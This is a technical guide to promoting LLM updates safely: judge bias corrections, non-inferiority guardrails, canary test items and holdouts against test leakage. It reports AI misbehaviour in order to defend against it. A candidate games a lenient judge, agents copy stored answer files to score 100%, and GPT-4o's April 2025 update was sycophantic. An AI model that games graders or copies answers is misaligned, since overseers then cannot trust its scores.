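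The judge can narrow this interval only if its item-by-item changes track the real ones. Applied to paired differences, PPI++ has a variance of:

labels-only variance × (1 − r² × n/(n + m))

where r is the correlation between the judge's changes and the objective changes. If r is 0.3, even unlimited judge grading reduces the number of labelled items needed by only 9%. Detecting a 4-point fall 80% of the time would take about 620 labelled items instead of 680. For a small difference between two similar models, most of the information has to come from the labels.

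### Youden's J as a warning sign

The quantity that keeps appearing in the denominators is Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a J of 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) argues that teams should choose judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) ÷ 2 and so ranks judges in the same order. Ordinary accuracy depends on the share of outputs that are right. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate if 90% of the outputs are right, yet its J is 0 and it can't distinguish any two models.

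Fiedler instead uses J to decide whether to trust a corrected estimate. A low J on either model makes corrections unstable. A difference in J between models, written ΔJ, is a reason not to share calibration between them. In the running example, J is about 0.66 on the incumbent and 0.40 on the candidate.

A judge's J can vary with the models it compares. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 had a J of 0.46 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.14 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 labels, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

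A team looking for gaming should also check which half of J has changed. Fiedler's formula for the error from using the incumbent's rates on the candidate treats them separately:

error = [a × change in sensitivity − (1 − a) × change in specificity] ÷ incumbent's J

Here a is the candidate's accuracy, and each change is the candidate's rate minus the incumbent's. A gamed gain comes from a fall in specificity. In the running example, specificity falls 25 points and sensitivity stays the same, so the error is 0.42 × 25 ÷ 0.66, or about 16 points, which is the whole gap between 58% and 74%. If sensitivity falls instead, that lowers the candidate's score.

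The fall in specificity is also easier to detect than the fall in accuracy. A sample of 200 outputs from each version would contain about 76 wrong outputs from the incumbent and 84 from the candidate. The estimated 25-point drop in specificity would have an interval of roughly 11 to 40 points. So 200 labels per version would probably be enough to show that the judge had become more lenient towards the candidate, but not whether the candidate was less accurate.

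### Fiedler's biology comparison

Fiedler tested the corrections by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 717 biology questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler used a third of them for calibration and the rest for testing. For the shared correction, Fiedler treated Qwen as an incumbent with existing labels and Gemma as a challenger with none. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals. One of the two judges, Gemma 4 31B, is a newer and larger model from the same family as Gemma 3 12B.

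| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

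The shared correction divided the raw difference by Qwen's J, which was 0.38 with Mistral Large and 0.53 with Gemma 4. This made an already wrong estimate two to three times worse, with intervals that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to use.

PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead by about 9 points. With half as many labels, its estimates were +14.9 and +13.7. A likely reason for the overstatement is the random split of the questions. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, so if Gemma did unusually well on those, the estimate would be too high. The close agreement between the two judges fits this explanation, since both used the same labelled questions. Fiedler concludes that no method fully succeeded here.

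The diagnostics had given a clear warning. Gemma's J was only 0.09 with Mistral Large as the judge and 0.18 with Gemma 4, and both intervals for ΔJ were well below zero. But this doesn't look like gaming, because most of the difference was in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and Gemma 4 accepted 97.5%, while both accepted 74.6% of Gemma's. The differences in specificity were smaller, and their intervals included zero.

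That identical 74.6% seems to have a common cause in Gemma's answers. Fiedler had removed the final answer letter and asked the judges whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer. Some of Gemma's responses may have reached the right letter with weak reasoning, or with too little reasoning left to assess. In that case the judges were assessing something somewhat different from whether the letter matched the answer key, and some of the judge errors in the table may have been fair criticism.

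An interval for ΔJ that includes zero isn't enough to show that a shared correction is reliable. On mathematics questions, both intervals for ΔJ included zero and the models differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated each model's accuracy by 39 points, but the errors cancelled, so its estimated difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly the true 2.6.

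### Which estimate to report

If a sound objective measure covers every item and tests the quality that the team cares about, the team should report that result alone as its estimate of accuracy. In the original running example, where all 1,000 items were checked, the team would report the 4-point fall. A correction would have no missing labels to estimate, and averaging in the judge score would only reintroduce the judge's bias. The judge score is still useful for diagnosis, because without it the team wouldn't know that its judge had become more lenient.

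Correction is worthwhile when only some of the outputs have labels, provided that the labeled outputs are a random sample from each version. Fiedler recommends PPI++ with separate labels for each model when J is moderate or high for both and ΔJ is close to zero. The team should compare the result with the labels-only estimate, since a large gap would point to a faulty sample or a calculation error. If J is low, changing the formula won't fix the comparison, and the team needs more labels or a more cautious claim. It can reuse the incumbent's error rates only after checking them on the candidate's own outputs, which requires some of the labels that reuse was meant to save.

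The labels also limit what a correction can achieve. In Wahi's code-quality benchmark, humans scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match those scores labelled the other 39. Correcting a judge with model-generated labels like these brings its scores closer to the labelling model's, but doesn't remove any errors the two models share.

The team should report the two changes side by side when the judge and the objective measure grade different qualities, or when it doesn't yet know why they disagree. Within a single case, Wahi's compliance tests likewise grade separately whether the agent classified a clause correctly, found the right passage and gave a sound reason, so a persuasive reason can't make up for a wrong classification. In the running example, the team would report the 8-point rise and the 4-point fall with their intervals, along with the judge's sensitivity and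 specificity on each version.

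## Promotion rules that block gamed candidates

After seeing that the judge pass rate rose 8 points and accuracy fell 4, the team still has to decide whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. Without a rule written beforehand, the team can easily find reasons to trust whichever number looks better.

The rule below gives each measure a role, as Spotify does in its A/B tests. A guardrail must not get worse by more than a fixed amount, called its non-inferiority margin. Here every guardrail is an objective measure. A success measure is one the candidate is supposed to improve, such as accuracy, cost, speed or the judge score.

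### The rule

```
if any integrity check fails:   HOLD     (repair the pipeline, run again)

harmful  = some guardrail has provably fallen by more than its margin
safe     = no guardrail has fallen by as much as its margin, provably
better   = some success measure has provably improved
diverged = the divergence check fired and nobody has found the cause yet

if diverged:                    HOLD     (find the cause)
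if harmful or not better:       REJECT
if not safe:                    HOLD     (test more items)
otherwise:                      PROMOTE
```

"Provably" refers to a one-sided test at the 5% level. The lowest plausible change is the measured change minus 1.645 standard errors, and the highest is the measured change plus the same amount. A guardrail is safe if the lowest plausible change is a smaller loss than the margin, and harmful if the highest is a larger loss than the margin.

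Integrity checks test whether the comparison worked. Both versions need an output for every item, similar shares of readable answers, and grades from the same judge version. The judge version must match because updating the judge flips more grades than rerunning it does. In Zhang and Yang's three pairs of old and new judges, the flip rate between versions was 12 to 35 percentage points higher than when one version scored the same material twice. A failed integrity check is not evidence against the candidate, so it leads to a hold.

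The plausible change in accuracy for the candidate in our running example is between −5.9 and −2.1 points, so even the smallest plausible loss exceeds the 2-point margin. The rule still puts the candidate on hold instead of rejecting it immediately, because the divergence check has fired. A parser that can't read the candidate's format would produce the same figures, so immediate rejection could discard a better model.

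The team's next step depends on the diagnosis. If the objective test was wrong, the team repairs it, regrades both versions and applies the rule again. If the candidate gamed the judge, the team stops counting the judge score as a measure of success. The candidate in the running example has no other improvement, so the team rejects it. If both measures were right and the candidate traded accuracy for clarity, the team promotes it only if the accuracy loss is within the margin already set.

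A high judge score can therefore earn a promotion, but it can't make up for a failed guardrail, as it could in a weighted average. Guardrails alone wouldn't be enough. The prompt with Wahi's stock passage raised the judge's pass rate but not precision. With enough items, that prompt would pass a guardrail on precision, and its judge score would count as a success. Only the divergence check would stop it. That check requires somebody to read outputs from every candidate whose only gain is on the judge.

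### "No proven decline" and "proven non-inferior"

Many teams use a weaker guardrail, which blocks a candidate only if the test shows it got worse. The difference is largest on small test sets. The first two rows below describe the running candidate, and the third describes one that gains and loses equal numbers of items.

| Items | Accuracy change | Lowest and highest plausible change | No proven decline? | Non-inferior within 2 points? |
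|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.0 | −10.1 and +2.1 | Passes | Fails |
| 1,000 | −4.0 | −5.9 and −2.1 | Fails | Fails |
| 2,170 | 0.0 | −1.3 and +1.3 | Passes | Passes |

With 100 items, a candidate that has truly lost 4 points would pass the weaker test about 72% of the time, but the non-inferiority test only about 1% of the time. The weaker test also becomes easier to pass as the number of items falls, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to test less.

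It would also fail most good candidates at that size. An equally accurate candidate would have to come out about 5 points ahead by luck to pass, which happens roughly one time in eight. The rule therefore holds an unproven candidate for testing on more items instead of rejecting it. *Beyond Winning* applies a similar standard to Spotify's own experiments, counting a neutral result as informative only if the experiment had enough data on every metric.

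### Choosing the margin and the number of items

If the candidate is truly as accurate as the incumbent, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

items = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of items that change ÷ margin²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% test and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. In the running example, the share of items that change from right to wrong or wrong to right is 14% (140 of 1,000). The table rounds up to the next ten. Its last column is for a rule with four such guardrails and one success measure, where each test needs a 96% chance of passing, as explained below.

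| Margin | Items for 80% power | Items for 96% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,660 | 16,150 |
| 2 points | 2,170 | 4,040 |
| 3 points | 970 | 1,800 |
| 5 points | 350 | 650 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. With its 1,000 items, the hypothetical team can use a margin no tighter than about 3 points. A candidate that changes fewer answers takes fewer items to check. If a small prompt edit changes the answers to only 5% of items, a 2-point margin needs about 780 items. A candidate that is truly 1 point worse is acceptable under a 2-point margin, but showing this would take about 8,660 items. When the items come in related groups, the test has to use a standard error that accounts for the grouping. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test for such data.

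No formula sets the margin. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* lists three considerations: how much the guardrail matters compared with the success measure, what a given change means in real units, and how small a loss the available data can rule out. Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) borrows a starting point from clinical trials, the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

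A margin is easier to judge when it is converted into mistakes. For a service that answers 50,000 requests a week, a 2-point margin allows up to 1,000 more wrong answers a week. If that is intolerable, the margin is too wide. A margin of zero is too strict, because an equally good candidate would pass only 5% of the time. A tight margin can be practical for a measure of a rare but serious failure. If only 1% of items change on that measure, about 2,480 items are enough for a margin of half a point.

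The team has to fix the margin before it sees the results. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its comparisons could support. One system scored 0.8 points above another, but the data could show only that the two were within about 4 points of each other. This is a useful way to report precision, but it would make a bad promotion rule. The running candidate would pass with a margin of 6 points, and a team that wanted to promote it could always choose that margin after seeing the results and argue that it was reasonable.

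The margin also has to apply to the worst plausible change, not the measured one. *OmniPilot* (2026), a system that advises on how to run language models on GPU clusters, promotes a new version of its prediction model if the error rises by no more than 0.5 percentage points. In the one promotion cycle it reports, the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%. This rule doesn't account for chance, so a version whose true error is more than half a point higher can pass by luck.

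A team with no history of guardrail results may not know what margin to set. Spotify suggests that such teams start by testing for proven declines, then set margins once they know how much their metrics normally vary. This is a reasonable start, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence of safety.

### Adding items during a hold

When a candidate is held for more items, the team may be tempted to keep adding items and retesting until the guardrail passes. Each retest gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by luck, so the real error rate rises above 5%. The team can avoid this by choosing one larger sample size in advance or by using a test designed for repeated checks.

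*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes such a test for cases where people have to label the items. The test treats the evidence as a series of bets against a hypothesis, such as that accuracy has fallen by at least the tolerance. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each new label raises or lowers it. At the 5% level, the procedure rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 40. If the hypothesis is true, none of the bets is favourable, so the wealth is unlikely to get that high however long the labelling goes on. Four such tests run together to give one of three verdicts: improved, worsened, or changed by no more than the tolerance.

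A judge helps choose which items people label. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual approach, concentrating on items where the judge's prediction is uncertain, can be slow. Suppose the judge assigns a 99% probability that only the new version answered an item correctly. It is still possible that only the old version did, and that outcome would move the estimate so far that every bet has to stay small. Their design therefore labels each item with a probability at least proportional to how far the true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. This should also suit a check for gaming, since the judge is likely to assign a high probability to a persuasive wrong answer being correct.

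Stopping a test early can reduce the number of examples it needs. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) simulated a deployment rule that required a 2-point improvement and stopped testing once that improvement was clear or looked unlikely. Across 100 random pairs of leading models, the rule used 63% of the examples that a fixed sample would have needed.

### Several guardrails and several success measures

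The rule combines many tests into one decision, and its error rates depend on how it combines them. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) work out these error rates for Spotify's rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. Spotify ships a change only if at least one success metric has improved, every guardrail is non-inferior, no metric has significantly declined, and no test of the experiment's quality has failed.

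When a candidate must pass every guardrail, the significance level doesn't need to be corrected for the number of tests. Suppose each guardrail is tested at the 5% level, and a candidate has lost too much accuracy but is fine on the other four guardrails. It can be promoted only if the accuracy test passes it by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other four tests as well can't raise its chance of promotion.

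A candidate can pass by improving on just one success measure, so each extra measure gives a worthless candidate another chance to pass. Success measures therefore need the Bonferroni correction. A team that counts the judge score, accuracy and cost as success measures should test each at the 1.7% significance level.

With guardrails, the danger is blocking good candidates. If each of five independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless candidate, all five pass only 33% of the time. With ten guardrails the figure is under 11%. The remedy is to divide the acceptable chance of a wrong block among the tests:

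chance that each test fails a good candidate = overall chance ÷ (number of guardrails + 1)

The extra 1 is for the success measures, which together count as one more condition. With four guardrails and a 20% overall chance of failing a good candidate, each test may fail one 4% of the time, which gives the 96% in the table above.

Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the full rule with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, and a change that should have shipped. Without correction, the change passed 25.5% of the time. Correcting only the significance levels raised this to 32.3%, and their full correction raised it to 85.9%. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the change passed 61.8% of the time even without correction. The correlation between guardrails measured on the same test items will usually fall between these two cases, so the correction requires more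 items than many teams need.

Spotify's extra test for declines matters when a sample is large enough to detect small losses. With 10,000 items and a measured loss of 1 point, the plausible changes run from −1.6 to −0.4, so the loss is provably real but also provably within a 2-point margin. The rule above would allow this change. Schultzberg and colleagues' rule would block it, because they keep the extra test in case teams set margins too wide. A team that doubts its margins can also choose to hold candidates with a proven decline.

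### Mechanical checks that outrank a judge

Wahi has used a related rule in production to review prompt edits. The system, PROCTOR, splits the work between four components. One model diagnoses failures, a second proposes an edit, and a third, the Teacher, grades the text of the edit. Only the fourth component, the Orchestrator, can change files or run tests, so only it can apply an edit and evaluate the result.

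Before the Teacher sees an edit, the Orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. The edit may add only one example and change only a couple of instructions. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must still parse and keep its output format. The Teacher can reject an edit that passes these checks but can't override a failure. The Orchestrator keeps an applied edit only if the pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before.

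Over about fifty iterations on ten test suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Edit added too many examples | 2 |
| Edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The Teacher approved all six edits that lowered pass rates, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These approvals are the best evidence for limiting a judge's authority, because reading the edits didn't reveal what they would do.

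Some of the other entries are less convincing. Wahi's table lists the placeholder as caught by the automatic checks, but it is the empty rubric that an early version of the system promoted until a human check caught it. Under the running team's rule, a count of unreadable outputs would be an integrity check and should stop such a candidate. Both rejections for too many examples involved conflicting instructions, since the models were allowed three examples but the mechanical check allowed one.

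It is hard to know how much the checks improved the final prompts, because no control group ran the same loop without them. The suites were also small, with as few as 9 cases, all the models came from one family, and Wahi is the only author.

The test for keeping an edit also doesn't account for noise. If an edit lowers accuracy by 4 points and items change at the rates in the running example, it would pass about 17% of the time on 100 cases and 43% of the time on 20. A non-inferiority test wouldn't fix this with 20 cases, because the margin would have to be about 21 points. A team with so few cases can detect a collapse like the one to 33.3%, but has to rely on mechanical checks and reading outputs for anything subtler.

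The mechanical checks take almost no compute. In the one run with complete records of token use, the three models used about 15,000 tokens (the small pieces of text models process) to diagnose, write and review the edit, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

### Canary cases

Wahi found the last problem in the table by accident. A suite of 47 contract-review cases included one with a faulty reference answer, which required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47.

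The agents in those runs could open files, and earlier results were still in their working folder, so they found the stored answers and copied them. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the score on the same suite fell from 100% to 68.1%. The same thing had happened on five other suites, where runs with access to the answers all scored 100% and clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

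Wahi now plants canary cases, which are test items that no system can pass honestly, so a pass suggests that the answers have leaked. These cases can expose gaming that a divergence check misses, because copied answers raise both the judge score and the objective result. They also work when nobody knows how the leak happened.

Wahi treats a perfect score on the whole suite as the alarm. Checking the canary itself is safer, because an agent could copy the canary's answer and still fail an ordinary item. A script should grade the canary where possible, since a lenient judge might accept a wrong answer and set off a false alarm. The team should leave canaries out of the accuracy figure, and it needs more than one for some protection against a system that copies only selected answers. An agent that recognizes that a canary is impossible and deliberately fails it would escape detection, though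 Wahi has not seen this happen.

If a candidate passes a canary, the team should hold both versions' results. The incumbent may have had access to the same answers, in which case its score is inflated too and the comparison is useless until the team closes the leak.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A promotion process can collect several kinds of evidence and still base its decision on the wrong ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

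OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched a model update. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and none of the hands-on tests explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. It considered holding the update on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users.

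The signals in favour of the update were less independent than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating as one of their measures. If users tend to reward agreement, both the training and the test favour sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

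This may not have been a judge-gamed improvement in the sense used here, since OpenAI's account doesn't attribute the good scores to a model judge, but users' ratings had a similar role. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations and, in some cases, an extra trial phase with volunteers.

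The rule at the start of this section would have missed this case too if sycophancy had no guardrail and nobody treated the testers' unease as a reason to stop. So the team should let a named reader put a candidate on hold without statistical evidence. The hold should lead to a specific test. In this case, the test would check whether the new model agrees with false or harmful statements more often than the old one. If the test finds a problem, the test becomes a guardrail for later candidates.

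### Should a failed guardrail be final?

Under a strict veto, a candidate that fails any objective check can't go live, however well it does elsewhere. One objection is that objective checks are often wrong. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so a strict test could reject many correct solutions. After the label error in Wahi's compliance system, a veto would have protected the wrong answers. If nobody can overrule a bad test, it can block every better model for months. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* recommends treating a scoring script as code that can be wrong, and suspecting it first when many unrelated systems all get the same absurd result.

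The other objection is that some gains are worth a loss. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company Meituan replaced GPT-5.4 in customer service with its own smaller model. A new version had to match the previous one on a combined score, do well in an online comparison and get a person's approval. The score combines accuracy on simulated cases, where software checks whether an action such as a refund took place, with an inspection of the conversations.

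After five rounds, the inspection found failures in 1.97% of the smaller model's cases and 4.60% of GPT-5.4's. The smaller model was less accurate than GPT-5.4 on simulated cases, at 94.1%, but their combined scores were almost equal, at 96.07 and 96.10 respectively. If the combined score is a simple average of simulation accuracy and the share of cases without a failure, which fits these figures, GPT-5.4's simulation accuracy was about 96.8%. A strict guardrail with a 2-point margin on simulated cases would therefore have blocked replacing GPT-5.4 with the smaller model. Yet users were about as satisfied with the smaller model, and it cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%.

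This is a good argument against a veto with a badly chosen margin, but a weaker one for averaging. A frontier model inspects live conversations for failures to use in training, and it also provides much of the evidence that the new model has improved. Jiang and colleagues keep training and evaluation cases separate, but a model could still learn the inspector's preferences, and averaging would let the resulting inspection gain offset a loss in completed refunds. If Meituan was willing to lose 3 points on simulated cases for a much cheaper service, it could have set a 3-point margin in advance and used cost as the success measure. It could then have promoted the same model without letting a larger inspection gain offset a larger loss.

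Holding flagged candidates for review, instead of rejecting them automatically, addresses much of the worry about broken tests. At Airbnb, guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month for review, and the company stopped about 5 of them (InfoQ, 2021). A strict veto would have stopped all 25. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, also recommends using judgment when the main metric improves but a guardrail metric worsens, by checking how large the loss is, whether it lasts and whether the guardrail reflects value to users. Both sources describe product experiments, not model comparisons, and neither shows how many of the changes that went ahead later did harm.

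Somebody will still want to promote some candidates that fail a guardrail the team has checked and found sound. An override should come from a named person who didn't build the candidate, with a written reason, the expected loss and a date for checking that loss. *OmniPilot* keeps a ledger of the data and results behind each version, and overrides could go in the same kind of record. A higher judge score should never be an acceptable reason, because the guardrail is there to prevent promotion based on the judge score alone.

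The team can also use the record to find guardrails that need work. If the team overrides the same guardrail five times and later checks find no harm, the test is probably faulty or the margin too tight, and the team should fix it before the next candidate arrives. If the checks do find harm, the team should stop granting that kind of override.

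## Keeping the check reliable when it is used again and again

The error rates in the promotion rule apply to a single candidate tested once. Most teams reuse the same items for months on dozens of candidates, and whoever builds the next candidate knows how the last one did. Both habits make it easier for a candidate to pass without being better.

### Luck among many candidates

Suppose the hypothetical team has 20 candidates that are all equal to the incumbent in the judge's eyes, so that with unlimited items every judge change would be zero. On 1,000 items, each measured change has a standard error of 1.39 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so:

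expected gain of the best candidate = 1.87 × 1.39 = 2.6 points

There is also about a 40% chance that the best candidate's 95% interval lies entirely above zero. The errors aren't fully independent, because all 20 comparisons share one incumbent. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the expected gain is 1.8 points.

A guardrail weakens in the same way. If it wrongly passes 5% of bad candidates, the chance that it passes at least one of 50 is:

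1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

The 5% applies to candidates whose loss is exactly at the margin, and much worse candidates pass less often.

Small losses can also add up. With 2,170 items and a 2-point margin, a candidate that is truly 1 point worse passes the guardrail about a third of the time. Five such promotions would leave the system 5 points worse, but no single comparison would show the full drop, because the team compares each candidate with a slightly worse incumbent than the last. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) credits Feng, Emerson and Simon with studying this problem in medical software, where it is called bio-creep. A team can guard against it by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

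### How a hidden test leaks

Even if nobody sees the test items, developers learn something from each result. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper about machine-learning competitions, describes an attack that uses only scores. Suppose a hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no answers. An attacker submits 400 random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. The kept sheets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined answer sheet would score about 57% on the hidden test but only 50% on any other test.

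The attacker only needs to know whether each sheet reached 50%, so replacing exact scores with a pass or fail doesn't stop the attack. Rounding the scores doesn't stop it either, unless the rounding steps are much larger than 1 ÷ √(number of items), which is 1.6 percentage points here.

A model team wouldn't do this deliberately, but a prompt optimizer that keeps every edit that passes does something similar. The leak can happen even within one round. In Wahi's system, the model that writes an edit gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections to its earlier drafts. Wahi notes that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be a real improvement or may only be better at satisfying the Teacher.

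Leaks don't always do much damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition and found little sign of overfitting to the public leaderboard. They suggest that people who use a hidden test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best do little to make it less reliable.

### Fresh items for the final test

The simplest remedy is to pick the winner on reused items and then test it once on items nobody has used. The 2.6 points gained by luck should then vanish, and the 5% error rate applies to that one test, however many candidates the team started with.

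A team that runs one final test a month with a 2-point margin needs about 26,000 fresh labelled items a year. It can move used items into its development set. A team with a large labelled pool can instead draw a new random sample for each test. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy on the pool, but it is weaker evidence about new inputs if the candidates have gradually become tuned to the pool.

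Wu and colleagues used such a pool of 49,968 images in a short experiment with an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on a random sample from the pool, so the system adopted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images but was 0.02 points worse on 25,000 draws from the pool, so the system kept the incumbent.

Wahi's holdouts were much smaller. The system split each suite once, showed the optimizing models only the training cases, and released only the overall pass rate on the rest. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalization. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, and re-running an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. The similar gains are consistent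 with a real improvement, but the holdout alone couldn't establish it.

Wahi's other holdouts had four to eight cases, so one case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points, and the pass rate could show only a very large drop. For suites of fewer than 20 cases, Wahi uses no holdout.

A team that tunes its judge's prompt on a calibration set also needs separate labels to measure the judge's error rates, because the judge may do better on the examples it was tuned on. Wahi's team adjusted a code-quality judge until its scores exactly matched the reference on 80% of 15 directories. On all 54 directories, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54 and their scores didn't change, the judge matched about 41% of the directories it hadn't been tuned on. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since a model produced 39 of the 54.

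### The Ladder algorithm

If fresh items are scarce, the team can release less information about the ones it has. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far:

1. Choose a step size, such as 2 points, and record the incumbent's accuracy, rounded to the nearest step.
2. Score a new candidate on the hidden items without showing anyone the result.
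3. If it beats the recorded best by more than one step, round the new score to the nearest step, record it and report it.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Starting from a recorded best of 62%, four candidates might produce these reports:

| Candidate | Accuracy on hidden items | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 63.1% | 62% |
| B | 64.7% | 64% |
| C | 65.5% | 64% |
| D | 66.3% | 66% |

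The developers don't find out that C did better than B, so they can't build on a difference that may be luck. But they also can't see real improvements smaller than a step.

The Ladder defeats the random-sheet attack because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by chance. Apart from constants, the worst-case errors with k submissions and n items are:

reporting every score: √(k ÷ n)

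Ladder: (log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by about 1.3. However, the Ladder's guarantee is loose for small tests. With 1,000 items and 20 submissions, the formula in the proof guarantees only that the reported score is within about 30 points of the true score. The Ladder did far better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack on 4,000 labels, where its scores had only a small bias.

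The Ladder also has a version that sets its step automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference, which is 1.18 points for accuracy in the running example. An equally good candidate would exceed that step by luck about 16% of the time, so a new record on the Ladder justifies running the final test but doesn't replace it.

The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If five groups in a company share their results but keep separate Ladders on the same hidden test, they would need about five times as many items, so they should share one Ladder.

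### An error budget spread over rounds

A team can also make its test stricter as the number of attempts grows. Wu and colleagues require that the error allowances for all rounds add up to no more than a fixed total. With a total of 5%, one schedule is:

allowance for round k = 5% ÷ (k × (k + 1))

The allowances add up to at most 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a bad candidate is also at most 5%, however many rounds there are. This holds only if each test is valid given everything the team did beforehand. Failed and abandoned attempts count as rounds, and restarting the software mustn't reset the count.

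The table applies this schedule to the 2-point margin in the running example. It shows how many items are needed for an equally good candidate to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Round | Error allowance | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,750 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3,670 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 5,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 6,060 |

A team that knows it will run ten rounds can allow a 0.5% error rate in each, which requires about 4,090 items per round. Without an error budget split across the rounds, each round requires 2,170.

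The value of the extra strictness depends on which mistakes it prevents. In four sets of simulations by Wu and colleagues, a plain 5% test accepted at least one change that didn't help in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and the budget cut this to about 0.2%. But almost all the changes that the plain test would have wrongly accepted had no effect, rather than a harmful one. The budgeted runs also missed more real improvements, so they ended with lower scores and used more evaluations.

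Much recent work on this problem concerns self-improving agents, which rewrite their own prompts or tools and keep the changes that score higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models that reused 40 questions to decide which prompt edits to keep. In one experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. Keeping every edit that raised the score led to 13 to 21 changes per run. On separate questions, 72% to 100% of those changes brought no improvement, and the smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy.

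PACE replaces this rule with a betting test similar to the one Zhou, Xie and Liu use. It bets only on items that one version got right and the other got wrong. The wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 each time the candidate was right and by 0.5 each time the incumbent was. The candidate passes if the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. The chance of wrongly accepting any one candidate is at most 5%, but PACE doesn't limit the chance of a wrong acceptance over a whole run. In the same experiment, it accepted fewer than one edit per run.

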